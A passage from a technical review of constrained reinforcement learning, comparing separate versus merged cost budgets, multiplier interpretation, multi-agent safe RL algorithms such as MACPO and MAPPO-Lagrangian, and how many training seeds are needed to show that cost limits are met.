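Raising only the hazard area budget from 0 to 25 adds 2.69 to the reward, and raising only the vase velocity budget from 0 to 25 adds 6.91. Raising both adds 13.63, more than the 9.60 sum of the separate gains. The same increase in the hazard area budget therefore adds 2.69 (0.11 per unit of budget) when the vase velocity budget is 0, and 6.72 (0.27 per unit) when it is 25. The reward lost to the hazard area limit thus depends on the vase velocity budget, even on one task with one agent.

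The difference of 4.03 is uncertain by about ±3 if the errors in the four rewards are independent, which they may not be, since the same five trained agents produced all of them. But the joint gain also exceeds the sum of the separate gains with budgets of 15, where loosening both adds 9.88 and the separate gains add up to 6.62. Poor training at 0 does not explain the difference. If the agent had earned more with three budgets of 0, the joint gain and each separate gain would have shrunk by the same amount, so the joint gain would have exceeded the sum by even more.

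This may be because some routes to the goal cross a hazard area and also run into a vase. The robot can use such a route only when both limits are loose. Limits can also interact in the opposite way. If the corridor robot can deliver parcels by passing close to Ana or by passing close to Ben, loosening either limit opens a route, and loosening the other as well adds little reward.

The vase contact and vase velocity costs are linked, because almost nothing except the robot can set a vase moving. If the robot had kept to its contact budget of 0, there would have been almost no vase velocity, and a larger velocity budget would not have helped. But loosening the velocity budget raised reward by 6.91, and vase contact rose from 0.34 to 0.87, further over its budget. Each step of contact came with about six steps of vase velocity, so loosening the velocity budget removed most of the penalty for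 hitting a vase. The gain of 6.91 therefore comes partly from exceeding the contact budget more often.

Loosening only the contact budget barely changed the contact cost, which Moghimi and Ávila Pires take as a sign that the agent doesn't spend a budget it cannot use. But the reward still rose by 2.50, almost as much as it did for hazard areas, perhaps again because the agent does so badly when all three budgets are 0. The contact budget clearly matters once the other two are looser. With both at 15, raising it from 0 to 15 increased the reward from 9.55 to 14.15.

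### Pressing buttons and pushing a box

The other two tasks, CarButton2 and CarPush2, are the harder button and pushing tasks. The table shows the effect of raising one budget from 0 to 25 while the others stayed at 0.

| Task and budget | Its own cost, before and after | Reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons: wrong buttons | 1.80 to 5.55 | 2.48 |
| Buttons: gremlins | 1.73 to 7.08 | 2.99 |
| Buttons: hazard areas | 1.63 to 4.24 | 1.80 |
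| Push: hazard areas | 1.59 to 7.86 | 2.77 |
| Push: pillars | 1.22 to 5.23 | 1.69 |

Changing a budget mainly affected the cost it limits. On the pushing task, for example, the cost of hitting pillars fell only slightly, to 1.03, when the hazard budget was raised.

On the button and pushing tasks, the joint gains in reward were close to the sum of the separate gains. Loosening all three budgets on the button task added 7.57, compared with a sum of 7.27, and loosening both on the pushing task added 4.60, compared with 4.46. With budgets of 15 on the button task, the joint gain was 5.87, lower than the sum of 7.09. These figures are rough, especially for the button task, where the reward with three budgets of 0 is uncertain by 1.71. Still, the strong interaction in the goal task seems to depend on that task's layout and costs and may not be typical.

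### Separate budgets compared with one merged budget

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also compare MC-UCP with ordinary UCP, which has one budget for the merged cost. Each cell gives the reward followed by the benchmark's total cost.

| Task | One budget of 0 | Separate budgets of 0 | One budget of 25 | Separate budgets of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 3.5; 3.1 | −0.33; 4.30 | 12.5; 17.2 | 14.15; 12.45 |
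| Buttons | −0.1; 2.8 | −0.23; 5.07 | 4.7; 16.0 | 5.64; 16.86 |
| Push | 1.6; 1.7 | 0.95; 2.81 | 5.3; 12.4 | 5.16; 9.42 |

In the two right-hand columns, separate budgets give more reward and less cost on the goal task, more reward at a similar cost on the button task, and about the same reward at a lower cost on the pushing task. Both versions used the same underlying learner, amount of training, and number of seeds and test episodes.

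The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the limits. MC-UCP has a critic for each cost, so it also learns from more detailed information. A version with three critics and one merged limit would show how much this helps, but Moghimi and Ávila Pires did not test one. The budgets differ too, since three budgets of 15 permit a summed cost of up to 45 in an episode. MC-UCP has no limit on the total. With budgets of 25 on the goal task, its total cost averaged 27.85, over the benchmark's limit, although each separate cost averaged well under 25. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also chose the budgets of 15 after testing 13 combinations on the goal task, whereas they tested four budgets for UCP.

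The two columns for budgets of 0 are a fairer test of training, because merged and separate limits of zero are the same problem. MC-UCP had a higher total cost on all three tasks and earned no more reward on any of them, so separate budgets made the problem harder to learn.

Training with a single merged limit can also earn more reward than separate budgets while staying under the benchmark's limit of 25. On the pushing task, an ordinary Lagrangian agent with UCP's learner, trained for a merged limit of 15, earned a reward of 9.2 at a total cost of 13.6, while MC-UCP never earned more than 5.55. MC-UCP's advantage is that a designer can choose how much of each cost to allow.

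### Multipliers as prices

In principle, a designer could read the price of a limit from its multiplier. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the multiplier is a *shadow price*, the value of one more unit of a limited resource. It is zero if the limit has slack, and it is accurate only for small changes. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a question-answering system with separate budgets for graph edges, interaction steps and tokens, gives the version for a CMDP. If $V(d_1,\dots,d_k)$ is the highest reward available under the limits, then under standard conditions

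$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial d_i}=\lambda_i.$$

If Ana's multiplier settled at 0.8, letting the robot spend one more step near her per episode would add about 0.8 points of reward, less than a tenth of the reward for one parcel.

UCP's multipliers need a different reading because they put a price on the excess. Raising the budget by 1 lowers the excess by 1 in episodes that are over budget and changes nothing in the others. One more unit of budget is therefore worth

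$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial b_i}=\lambda_i\,P(C_i>b_i).$$

With a multiplier of 3 and one episode in ten over budget, the reward gained per extra unit of budget is 0.3. Moghimi and Ávila Pires publish no multipliers, so this rate can only be calculated from differences in reward. On the goal task, raising all three budgets together added 1.11 reward per unit between 0 and 5, 0.72 between 10 and 15, and 0.22 between 15 and 25.

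The best possible reward, $V$, flattens in this way as a single limit on average cost is loosened, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves the same for several limits. $V$ is concave in all the limits together, so when they are loosened in fixed proportion, each further unit adds no more reward than the last. But loosening one limit can still increase the reward gained by loosening another. For example, $V=\sqrt{d_1d_2}$ is concave, but if both limits start at 0, loosening either one alone to 25 adds nothing, while loosening both to 25 adds 25.

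The proof does not cover limits on the cost of each single episode. Suppose a robot can do its task only by being unsafe for 25 steps in a row. It can do the task in half of its episodes if the average cost per episode is limited to 12.5. If that limit applies to every episode instead, the robot can never do the task, so its reward stays at zero until the limit reaches 25 and then jumps.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that penalties are hard to set by hand when an agent has several requirements, because the penalties interact. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy. They tried seven penalties for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, every penalty met it and many gave good rewards. With the lava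 requirement added, only two of 49 settings met both requirements and gave good rewards, and with all three requirements, none of 343 did. The two successful settings were a marker penalty of 0.10 with a lava penalty of 2.0, and a marker penalty of 0.25 with a lava penalty of 1.0. Each setting had one training run, so luck may have played a part, but a designer who tuned the marker penalty alone could not have known which value would still work with lava.

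### The table as a Pareto front

A *Pareto front* is the set of policies that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024) find such a front by solving a sequence of problems, each with one objective and some constraints. A simpler approach is to solve the problem once for every combination of limits on a grid. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) explains that each solution is then weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on every measure. This guarantee holds only if the solver finds the exact optimum, and a finite grid only approximates the front.

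MC-UCP's results resemble such a grid, but the solutions are approximate. Five of the 13 budget combinations tested on the goal task have a lower average reward and higher average costs of all three kinds than some other combination. One of the five is the combination of 25, 0 and 25, which gave the clearest evidence of interaction. When all three budgets were 15, the average reward was 14.15 instead of 13.30, the cost in hazard areas was about half as high, and both vase costs were lower. A designer who accepts the costs that result from budgets of 25, 0 and 25 should therefore set all three budgets to 15.

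## Limits for each agent in safe multi-agent MuJoCo

Cost limits can be set for each agent as well as for each hazard. The formal problem in safe multi-agent MuJoCo gives every agent its own costs and limits, but in the published tasks all the agents share one cost, so the experiments test only a single limit.

### The constrained Markov game

A *constrained Markov game* extends the CMDP to a team of $n$ agents. At each step, every agent $i$ chooses an action $a^i$. The whole team receives one reward, $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, which depends on the situation $s$ and on everyone's actions $\mathbf{a}$. Agent $i$ also incurs its own costs $C^i_1,\dots,C^i_{m^i}$, which depend on the situation and its own action. If $J$ is the team's expected total reward and $J^i_j$ is the expected total of agent $i$'s $j$-th cost, the problem is

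$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^i_j(\pi)\le c^i_j\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } j=1,\dots,m^i.$$

Three agents with two costs each therefore have six limits, and the team's policy is feasible only if all six hold.

Suppose two delivery robots work in the corridor, and each may spend at most 25 steps per episode too close to a person. If the first robot stops in the middle of the corridor, the second has to squeeze past Ana and incurs a cost that the first robot caused. Gu and colleagues allow for such delayed effects. In their example, a car runs a red light. The other cars may not be in danger of hitting a pedestrian right away, but they may be later, as traffic builds up.

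### One robot, one cost

The agents in these tasks control different parts of one simulated body. In HalfCheetah 2×3, two agents each control three joints of a two-legged robot. In Ant 4×2, four agents each control two joints of a four-legged robot.

Gu and colleagues define the cost in the Ant tasks as

$$c_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } 0.2\le z_{\text{torso}}\le 1.0 \text{ and } |x_{\text{torso}}-x_{\text{wall}}|\ge 1.8,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

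This cost is described as being "for an agent", but its formula has no index for the agent and depends only on the position of the robot's torso. When the torso is within 1.8 metres of the wall, the agent moving the front legs and the agent moving the back legs receive the same cost. Falling over also counts the same as coming near the wall. In the HalfCheetah tasks, the cost is 1 when the torso is less than 9 metres from a moving bomb.

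Safety-Gymnasium replaces the walls and bombs with a speed limit for the whole robot. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, ran these tasks with SafePO's versions of the algorithms and confirmed that every agent receives the same cost. They list as a limitation that nobody has tested separate costs for each agent on their benchmarks.

If all $n$ agents have the same cost and the same limit, the $n$ constraints are identical. Ant 4×2, for example, has four agents but effectively one constraint. If the four agents had different limits on the same cost, only the lowest limit would matter. Adding agents makes the robot harder to coordinate but doesn't add a safety requirement.

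Shmueli and Shperberg's formulation allows agents to have different costs but puts a single limit on their average. With four agents and a limit of 25, one agent could have a cost of 80 and the others 0, and the team would still meet the limit with an average of 20. They note that limiting each agent individually would need a separate multiplier for each one.

### How MACPO updates the agents in turn

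Gu and colleagues proposed two training algorithms along with the benchmark. The first, multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), extends CPO to teams. If all the agents changed their policies at once, changes that help separately might clash, so MACPO updates the agents one after another:

1. Put the agents in a random order.
2. Let the first agent look for the new policy with the highest predicted team reward, while the others keep their old policies.
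3. Accept only policies that keep the agent's own predicted costs within its limits, and that are close enough to its old policy to keep every other agent within its limits too.
4. Repeat this for the next agent, taking into account the changes that earlier agents have made.

The third step relies on a bound for how much the whole team's changes can raise one agent's cost. If $\pi$ is the old team policy and $\bar\pi$ the new one, then

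$$J^i_j(\bar\pi)\;\le\;J^i_j(\pi)+L^i_j(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i_j\sum_{h=1}^{n}D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i_j=\frac{4\gamma\max|A^i_j|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L^i_j$ is the predicted change in cost from agent $i$'s new policy. $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ measures how much an agent's action probabilities have changed in the situation where they changed most. The advantage $A^i_j$ is the extra cost of an action compared with what the agent would usually do in the same situation. The bound depends on the other agents only through how much their policies change, so an agent can avoid pushing its teammates over their cost limits by changing its own policy very little.

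Gu and colleagues use this bound to derive a theorem that the team's reward never falls during training and that every policy produced in training meets all of each agent's limits. If the theorem held in practice, the agents would never break a limit while learning, which the usual algorithms for limits on average cost do not guarantee.

The proof works only if the initial policy already meets all the limits, so that each update goes from one feasible policy to another. Gu and colleagues state the theorem without this condition, and their description of the algorithm allows an unsafe initial policy. The theorem does not cover their experiments, which start with unsafe policies.

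The permitted changes are also too small for practical training. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Gu and colleagues use, and a largest cost advantage of 1 (a modest value chosen for illustration), $\nu$ is 39,600. If an agent has 5 units of cost to spare, the whole team's combined policy change can then be at most about 0.00013. The practical version of MACPO allows each agent an average change of 0.0065 in the MuJoCo tasks. For a change of that size, the bound only guarantees that the cost rises by at most 257, which is uninformative because a discounted cost of 0 or 1 per step can never total more than 100.

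The practical version therefore replaces the guarantee with approximations:

- It limits the average change in action probabilities over sampled situations instead of the largest change anywhere.
- It treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters near the current policy.
- It estimates both from a limited number of episodes.

When an update is infeasible, MACPO takes a step that only lowers the cost. Gu and colleagues give this recovery step for agents with a single cost. They don't say which cost to lower first when an agent breaks two limits.

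The practical version also drops the part of the theory that protects teammates. It fixes the size of each agent's permitted change in advance, regardless of how close the other agents are to their limits, and checks only that agent's own costs. In the corridor, the first robot could learn to block the way because this lets it deliver more parcels. Blocking would not change its own cost, and the second robot's cost would not restrict the first robot's update. The second robot could respond only by changing its own behaviour, perhaps by waiting. The MuJoCo tasks cannot show how often this happens, because each agent's cost there is the cost of the whole robot.

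### MAPPO-Lagrangian

The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, is simpler. It builds on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO that ignores costs. The agents again update in turn, but each one subtracts its costs, weighted by its own multipliers, from the team's reward. An agent trains on

$$A_R-\sum_j\lambda^i_j A^i_j,$$

where $A_R$ is the advantage of its action for the team's reward. In the single-agent corridor, entering Ana's limit five times multiplied the penalty by five. That does not happen here, since each agent subtracts only its own copy of the cost.

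In the published algorithm, the multipliers also keep their values for less time than the ones in the corridor. They reset to zero whenever an agent begins an update, then rise or fall over five training passes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five passes can be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training. They expected MACPO to control costs more steadily because it treats the limits as hard constraints on each update.

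For MAPPO-Lagrangian, Gu and colleagues list a multiplier step size of 0.001, whereas SafePO uses 0.78. Results from the two sources may therefore reflect quite different penalties.

### The first results, and eight tasks with a limit of 25

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms with five seeds on nine tasks, made by dividing each of three robots in three ways. The limits were 0.2 for Ant, 1 for ManyAgent Ant (a longer robot) and 5 for HalfCheetah. Without discounting, a limit of 0.2 allows one unsafe step in every five episodes.

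MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both started with unsafe policies and soon brought the cost close to zero. MAPPO and two other algorithms that ignore costs went far over the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it earned more than MAPPO. Neither safe algorithm ever earned more than HAPPO, the best of the algorithms that ignore costs. Gu and colleagues published these results only as curves, so readers cannot count how many runs ended within their limits.

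Ji and colleagues later tested the algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium's eight multi-agent speed tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each cell lists the reward, then the cost.

| Robot and division | MAPPO (ignores costs) | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2×4 | 4,260; 894.1 | 2,423; 0.0 | 2,169; 3.4 |
| Ant, 4×2 | 4,309; 950.3 | 2,171; 0.0 | 2,172; 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah, 2×3 | 5,058; 975.5 | 1,751; 0.3 | 2,470; 32.1 |
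| HalfCheetah, 6×1 | 5,062; 980.7 | 1,439; 0.6 | 1,831; 9.3 |
| Hopper, 3×1 | 2,115; 564.6 | 1,002; 0.0 | 461; 25.8 |
| Humanoid, two agents | 975; 158.6 | 527; 21.0 | 512; 32.5 |
| Swimmer, 2×1 | 39.9; 101.9 | 27.9; 59.7 | −4.0; 20.8 |
| Walker2d, 2×3 | 2,691; 574.7 | 1,619; 0.3 | 714; 30.2 |

MACPO broke the limit on four of the eight tasks and MAPPO-Lagrangian on one, although the theory would suggest the reverse. MACPO's violations were small, and on Hopper it barely exceeded the limit. But of the four tasks where it broke the limit, MACPO earned more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian only on HalfCheetah 2×3. It earned less on Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d.

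MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit only on Swimmer, where its cost was more than twice the limit. MACPO met the limit there, but with a negative reward, so it had not learned the task. The summary table in the main text of Ji and colleagues' paper leaves out Swimmer, so MAPPO-Lagrangian appears in that table never to exceed the limit.

MAPPO-Lagrangian was extremely cautious on six of the eight tasks. Its cost was below 1, although the limit was 25, and it earned between 28% and 60% of MAPPO's reward. The reward on HalfCheetah also fell as more agents controlled the robot. PPO-Lagrangian, which controls the whole body with one policy, earned 3,025 in the same benchmark, while MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 1,751 with two agents and 1,439 with six. The number of limits was always one, so it does not explain the drop. The number of agents may not explain all of it, because the algorithms' networks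 and settings also differ.

### Reruns with ten times as much training

Shmueli and Shperberg ran both algorithms for 10 million steps with SafePO's standard settings and also recorded the results after 1 million steps. They used three seeds, except for MACPO on HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, which had two. They also tried much tighter limits, mostly close to those Gu and colleagues had used for obstacles. Each cell again shows reward and cost.

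| Task and limit | MACPO, 1 million | MACPO, 10 million | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 1 million | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2×4, limit 25 | 268; 0.2 | 798; 10.5 | 439; 0.1 | 1,580; 1.4 |
| Ant 2×4, limit 0.2 | 299; 0.19 | 859; 1.21 | 520; 0.29 | 1,549; 0.13 |
| Ant 4×2, limit 25 | 374; 0.3 | 1,287; 23.6 | 562; 0.3 | 1,866; 0.1 |
| Ant 4×2, limit 1 | 315; 0.60 | 1,098; 3.36 | 552; 0.92 | 1,723; 0.43 |
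| HalfCheetah 2×3, limit 25 | 207; 0.0 | 1,374; 22.0 | 791; 0.2 | 1,141; 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah 2×3, limit 5 | 181; 0.00 | 1,317; 5.00 | 775; 0.23 | 1,138; 0.10 |

After 1 million steps, MACPO met all six limits, while MAPPO-Lagrangian narrowly exceeded one. After 10 million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian met all six, while MACPO exceeded both tight limits on Ant and had an average cost exactly at the limit of 5 on HalfCheetah. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute the low early costs to robots that had not yet learned to move properly. A robot that barely walks cannot break a speed limit, so a low cost early in training does not show that an algorithm can enforce one.

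Some MACPO runs exceeded the cost limit even where the average was within it. On Ant 4×2 with a limit of 25, its three runs had an average cost of 23.6 with a standard deviation of 6.0, so at least one run must have had a cost of 27 or more.

Tightening the limit hardly affected MAPPO-Lagrangian. On Ant 2×4, its reward fell by only 2% when the limit dropped from 25 to 0.2, because its cost was already far below 25. This small drop doesn't show that strict limits have little effect on reward in general, because MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward can be low even under a loose limit. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, its reward was less than half that of Shmueli and Shperberg's own method, which reached 2,527 at a cost of 16.6.

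The reruns also differ from the results of Ji and colleagues, even though both used SafePO. MACPO's cost on HalfCheetah 2×3 was above the limit in the earlier results, at 32.1, and below it in the reruns, at 22.0. Its reward was 2,470 in the earlier results and 1,374 in the reruns. Part of the difference may arise because Shmueli and Shperberg average the last episodes of training, while Ji and colleagues run separate test episodes.

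### Learning from a simulated team

Shmueli and Shperberg's method, CA-MAMBA, learns a model of the environment and trains the agents mostly on episodes that the model generates. It predicts a cost for each agent but averages the predictions and uses one multiplier for the whole team. It sets this multiplier from the cost of real episodes, because the model underestimated the cost in 17 of the 18 runs they checked, often by about a third.

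With a limit of 25, CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as the other two algorithms after 1 million steps, and its average cost was within the limit on all three tasks. But on Ant 2×4, its average cost had reached 83 after 800,000 steps, before falling to 17.4. Over all of training, CA-MAMBA exceeded the limit by more in total than MACPO did.

CA-MAMBA had more difficulty with tight limits, and exceeded all three with its usual multiplier. On Ant 2×4, its cost was 24.3, where the limit was 0.2. On HalfCheetah, the multiplier rose too slowly to meet the limit of 5, and the cost ended at 18.2. Replacing the multiplier with a fixed weight of 1, and rescaling rewards and costs to vary by similar amounts, kept the cost below 3 and earned about the same reward.

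A fixed penalty can therefore work if its weight is right. In the strategy game StarCraft, where the cost is the number of units the team loses, a fixed weight of 1 also did better than the learned multiplier. With a weight of 5, the agents learned to avoid fighting and won no battles.

StarCraft is closer to a real test of individual limits, since each agent is a separate unit that can die. But Shmueli and Shperberg count every loss against the whole team. If the limit is one lost unit per battle, a policy that always sacrifices the same unit meets it, as does one that spreads the losses evenly. Separate limits could distinguish these policies, for example by allowing each of eight units to die in at most one battle in eight.

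### Dividing a shared cost among agents

Some costs belong to the whole team. If three robots carry a package and it hits an obstacle, it may be unclear which robot caused the collision. Assigning the full cost to all three signals that something went wrong but doesn't identify which robot should have acted differently. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) argues that equal penalties can lead to deadlock. To get around an obstacle, one robot may need to push sideways while the others keep pushing forwards, but an equal penalty discourages all three.

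SafeDiSTL divides the cost among the agents according to how much each one's action affected the outcome. It first measures how badly the team broke the constraint at each step, and adds cost only when the violation exceeds its previous maximum, by the amount of the excess. If a package is 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3 centimetres too close to an obstacle over five steps, the costs are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0, which add up to 5, the worst violation of the episode.

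It then calculates a sensitivity $z_{i,t}$ for each agent, using a simulator that can compute derivatives. The sensitivity shows how much a small change in agent $i$'s action at step $t$ would have changed the safety margin of the whole episode, including any delayed effects. If $\Delta c_t$ is the new charge and $N$ the number of agents, agent $i$ receives

$$\tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_{j,t}}.$$

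With sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, a cost of 3 becomes 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9 for the three agents. The average is still 3, so dividing the cost this way does not change the team's cost. A single multiplier rises or falls with the team's cost, and no agent has a limit on its own share.

The sensitivity measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so a robot that pulls the package away from the obstacle can receive the same share as one that pushes it equally hard towards the obstacle. Zheng and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

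SafeDiSTL was tested with six seeds on three tasks outside MuJoCo. In the first, three robots push a package to a goal past one, two or three obstacles. The table gives the percentage of episodes without any violation, followed by the percentage in which the package also reached the goal. The equal-shares row shows the better of two versions of SafeDiSTL that assign the same cost to every robot.

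| Method | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 10.4; 8.8 | 4.5; 2.5 | 2.6; 1.0 |
| MACPO | 9.1; 0.0 | 8.0; 0.0 | 7.5; 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.4; 7.0 | 22.8; 4.5 | 21.2; 2.2 |
| Equal shares | 75.3; 5.6 | 73.3; 4.1 | 70.8; 0.6 |
| SafeDiSTL | 82.0; 35.6 | 55.4; 16.2 | 17.4; 3.5 |

MACPO avoided violations in fewer than 10% of episodes and never got the package to the goal. With one obstacle, it was no safer than MAPPO, which is trained without the constraint. The test is stricter than a limit on average cost, since a single step too close to an obstacle makes the episode count as a violation. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian used a separate network for each robot, while the other three methods used one network for all robots, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the cost.

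The equal-shares row is a better control. With two or three obstacles, robots with equal shares had fewer violations than robots trained with SafeDiSTL, but they rarely moved the package to the goal. Dividing the cost by influence mainly helped the robots finish the task. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's violations were frequent, and its advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian in safe deliveries was small compared with the variation between runs.

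MACPO did better on the other two tasks. In the second, four agents have to stay within communication range while they pass through gaps between obstacles. They stayed connected from start to finish in 31% of episodes with MACPO, 57% with MAPPO-Lagrangian and 55% with SafeDiSTL. They both stayed connected and reached the goal in 44% of episodes with SafeDiSTL, 33% with MAPPO-Lagrangian and 4% with MACPO.

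In the third task, six regions control how much traffic enters a shared city centre. MACPO never overloaded the centre but completed only 48% as many trips as MAPPO. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO and spent 0.3% as much time over the limit. One version with equal shares did about as well, with 79% as many trips as MAPPO and 0.5% as much time over the limit, so dividing the cost according to influence had no clear benefit in this task.

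SafeDiSTL can also combine a shared cost with individual ones. Each robot would then have the shared multiplier for the package and a separate multiplier for each of its own limits, such as its distance from a wall. A robot could not make up for hitting a wall by having a small share of the package's collisions. But each of the three tasks has only one shared constraint, and in the navigation task Zheng and colleagues switched off the separate costs for obstacles and boundaries.

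## Variation between training runs and between episodes

Two studies ran MACPO from the same library on the same HalfCheetah task, and its average cost was over the limit in one and under it in the other. Differences like this can arise in three ways. First, different random seeds can lead to different policies. A robot in a corridor may learn to wait for a person to pass when trained from one seed, and to squeeze by when trained from another. Second, a trained robot's cost varies between episodes because some are more crowded than others. Third, the policy keeps changing during training, so its cost depends on when researchers measure it.

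### Seeds, test episodes and ± figures

Most studies train between three and ten agents per task:

| Study | Seeds | Episodes behind each result | Meaning of ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | 3 | Measured during training | No ± in the summary table |
| Ji and colleagues (library comparison) | 3 | 10 evaluations | No ± |
| Yao and colleagues | 5 | 20 per seed | Standard deviation |
| Wagner and colleagues | 5 | Last 50 in training | Standard deviation |
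| Moghimi and Ávila Pires | 5 | 1,000 per seed | 95% confidence interval |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10 | 128 | 95% confidence interval |

More test episodes cannot make up for having few seeds. If average costs differ between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, and between episodes of one policy with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the overall average from $S$ seeds with $m$ episodes each has a variance of

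$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{S\,m}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is $\sigma_s=8$ between training runs and $\sigma_e=20$ between episodes of the same run. With five seeds and 20 episodes per seed, the standard error is 4.1. Running 1,000 episodes per seed only lowers it to 3.6, while using ten seeds with 20 episodes each lowers it to 2.9.

A ± figure can be a standard deviation, which describes how much runs differ, or a confidence interval, which describes how precisely they estimate the average. The usual 95% interval extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average with three runs, 1.24 with five and 0.72 with ten. Tomilin and colleagues used 20 seeds on eight CRAX tasks to measure how the interval narrows as seeds are added. It extended about 90% of the average either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. It narrowed slowly after that, so they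 chose ten seeds for their main experiments.

Some published ± figures cannot be exactly what their labels say. Wagner and colleagues describe their ± figures as variation across five seeds, and give CPO's cost on the car's circle task as 0.98 ± 6.63. But costs are never negative, and five non-negative numbers that average 0.98 cannot have a standard deviation above 2.2 (the average times $\sqrt5$). The 6.63 must therefore include some other variation, such as changes between episodes or late in training.

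A large standard deviation can also mean that runs fall into two groups. With a cost limit of zero, TRPO-Lagrangian's share of safe episodes on the Hopper speed task was 0.6 ± 0.5. A share must lie between 0 and 1, so a spread this wide requires some values near 1 and others near 0. The simplest explanation is that about three of the five runs were almost always safe and two almost never were. In that case, the average of 0.6 does not describe any individual run.

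### How much three or five runs can prove

Suppose every run in an experiment meets its limit. If the true chance of failure is $p$, then $n$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all within the limit | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
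| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |

An algorithm that succeeds in three runs out of three may therefore still fail more often than it succeeds. Getting the bound on its failure rate below 10% takes 29 runs without a failure, nearly three times as many runs as any study in the first table used.

Three or five training runs per algorithm can also be too few to show that one algorithm meets a cost limit more reliably than another. If two equally reliable algorithms are run three times each, and three of the six runs meet the limit, those three will all belong to the same algorithm one time in ten. With five runs each, a difference of five successes to two could easily be luck, since seven successes would be split at least this unevenly about one time in six.

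Measuring the size of the cost gives more information than counting successes, provided the agent stays well below its limit. With a standard deviation of 8 between runs, five runs that average 15 have a 95% interval of about 5 to 25, which is just enough to show that the algorithm's average cost is within a limit of 25. If the runs averaged 24, showing this would take about 250 runs. Agents trained with a multiplier often settle close to the limit, where a handful of seeds is too few to show whether the average cost is within it. These intervals also rely on costs being roughly normally distributed across runs, which would not hold for runs that split into two groups like those on the Hopper task.

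Moghimi and Ávila Pires apply a stricter rule when they choose a budget for UCP, requiring the expected cost to be below 25 with 95% confidence across seeds. The PID result from Spoor and colleagues averaged just within the limit but would fail this rule, because its interval runs from about 19 to 31.

### Several limits in the same run

Success rates for the separate limits only give a range for joint satisfaction. If limit $i$ holds in a share $p_i$ of runs, the share in which all $k$ limits hold satisfies

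$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)\;\le\;P(\text{all hold})\;\le\;\min_i p_i,$$

with the lower bound replaced by zero if it is negative. For three limits that each hold in 90% of runs, the range is 70% to 90%. Joint satisfaction is 90% if the same runs break all three limits and 70% if no run breaks more than one. If the failures are independent, it is $0.9^3$, or 73%.

Redundant constraints should bring the joint success rate closer to 90%, because the same runs tend to break them. Conflicting constraints could lower it below 73%, since a run that stays too close to Ana is likely to have kept well away from Ben. Multiplying the separate success rates would then overstate how often both people are protected.

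A summary of the largest normalised cost depends on whether the averaging comes before or after taking the maximum. Here are two runs of the corridor robot:

| | Near Ana | Near Ben | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Run 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Each run breaks a limit, but the largest of the averages is 0.9, which suggests that the robot respects both limits. The average of the largest costs is 1.4. This average can never be lower than the largest of the averages, because in every run the largest cost is at least as high as the cost near Ana and the cost near Ben.

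Even the more cautious figure, the average of each run's largest cost, can hide failures. If the largest cost is 0.5 in four runs and 2.5 in a fifth, the average is 0.9, which is below the limit of 1 even though the fifth run exceeds it. Because costs are never negative, the share of runs that break at least one limit cannot exceed this average. An average of 0.65 therefore guarantees only that at least 35% of runs meet every limit, although the true share may be much higher.

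Yao and colleagues describe each of their scores as an average, which suggests that they take the largest cost before averaging. A few bad results can change how methods compare. On the car's circle task with two costs, adding all gradients had a largest cost of 5.57 ± 12.24 with SAC, but an average of 0.88 with the other three algorithms. If the ± describes the spread over five seeds, nearly all of the cost with SAC came from one run at about 27 times the limit. Without SAC, adding all gradients would have looked slightly safer on this task than GradS, which averaged 1.02.

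### Episodes over the limit

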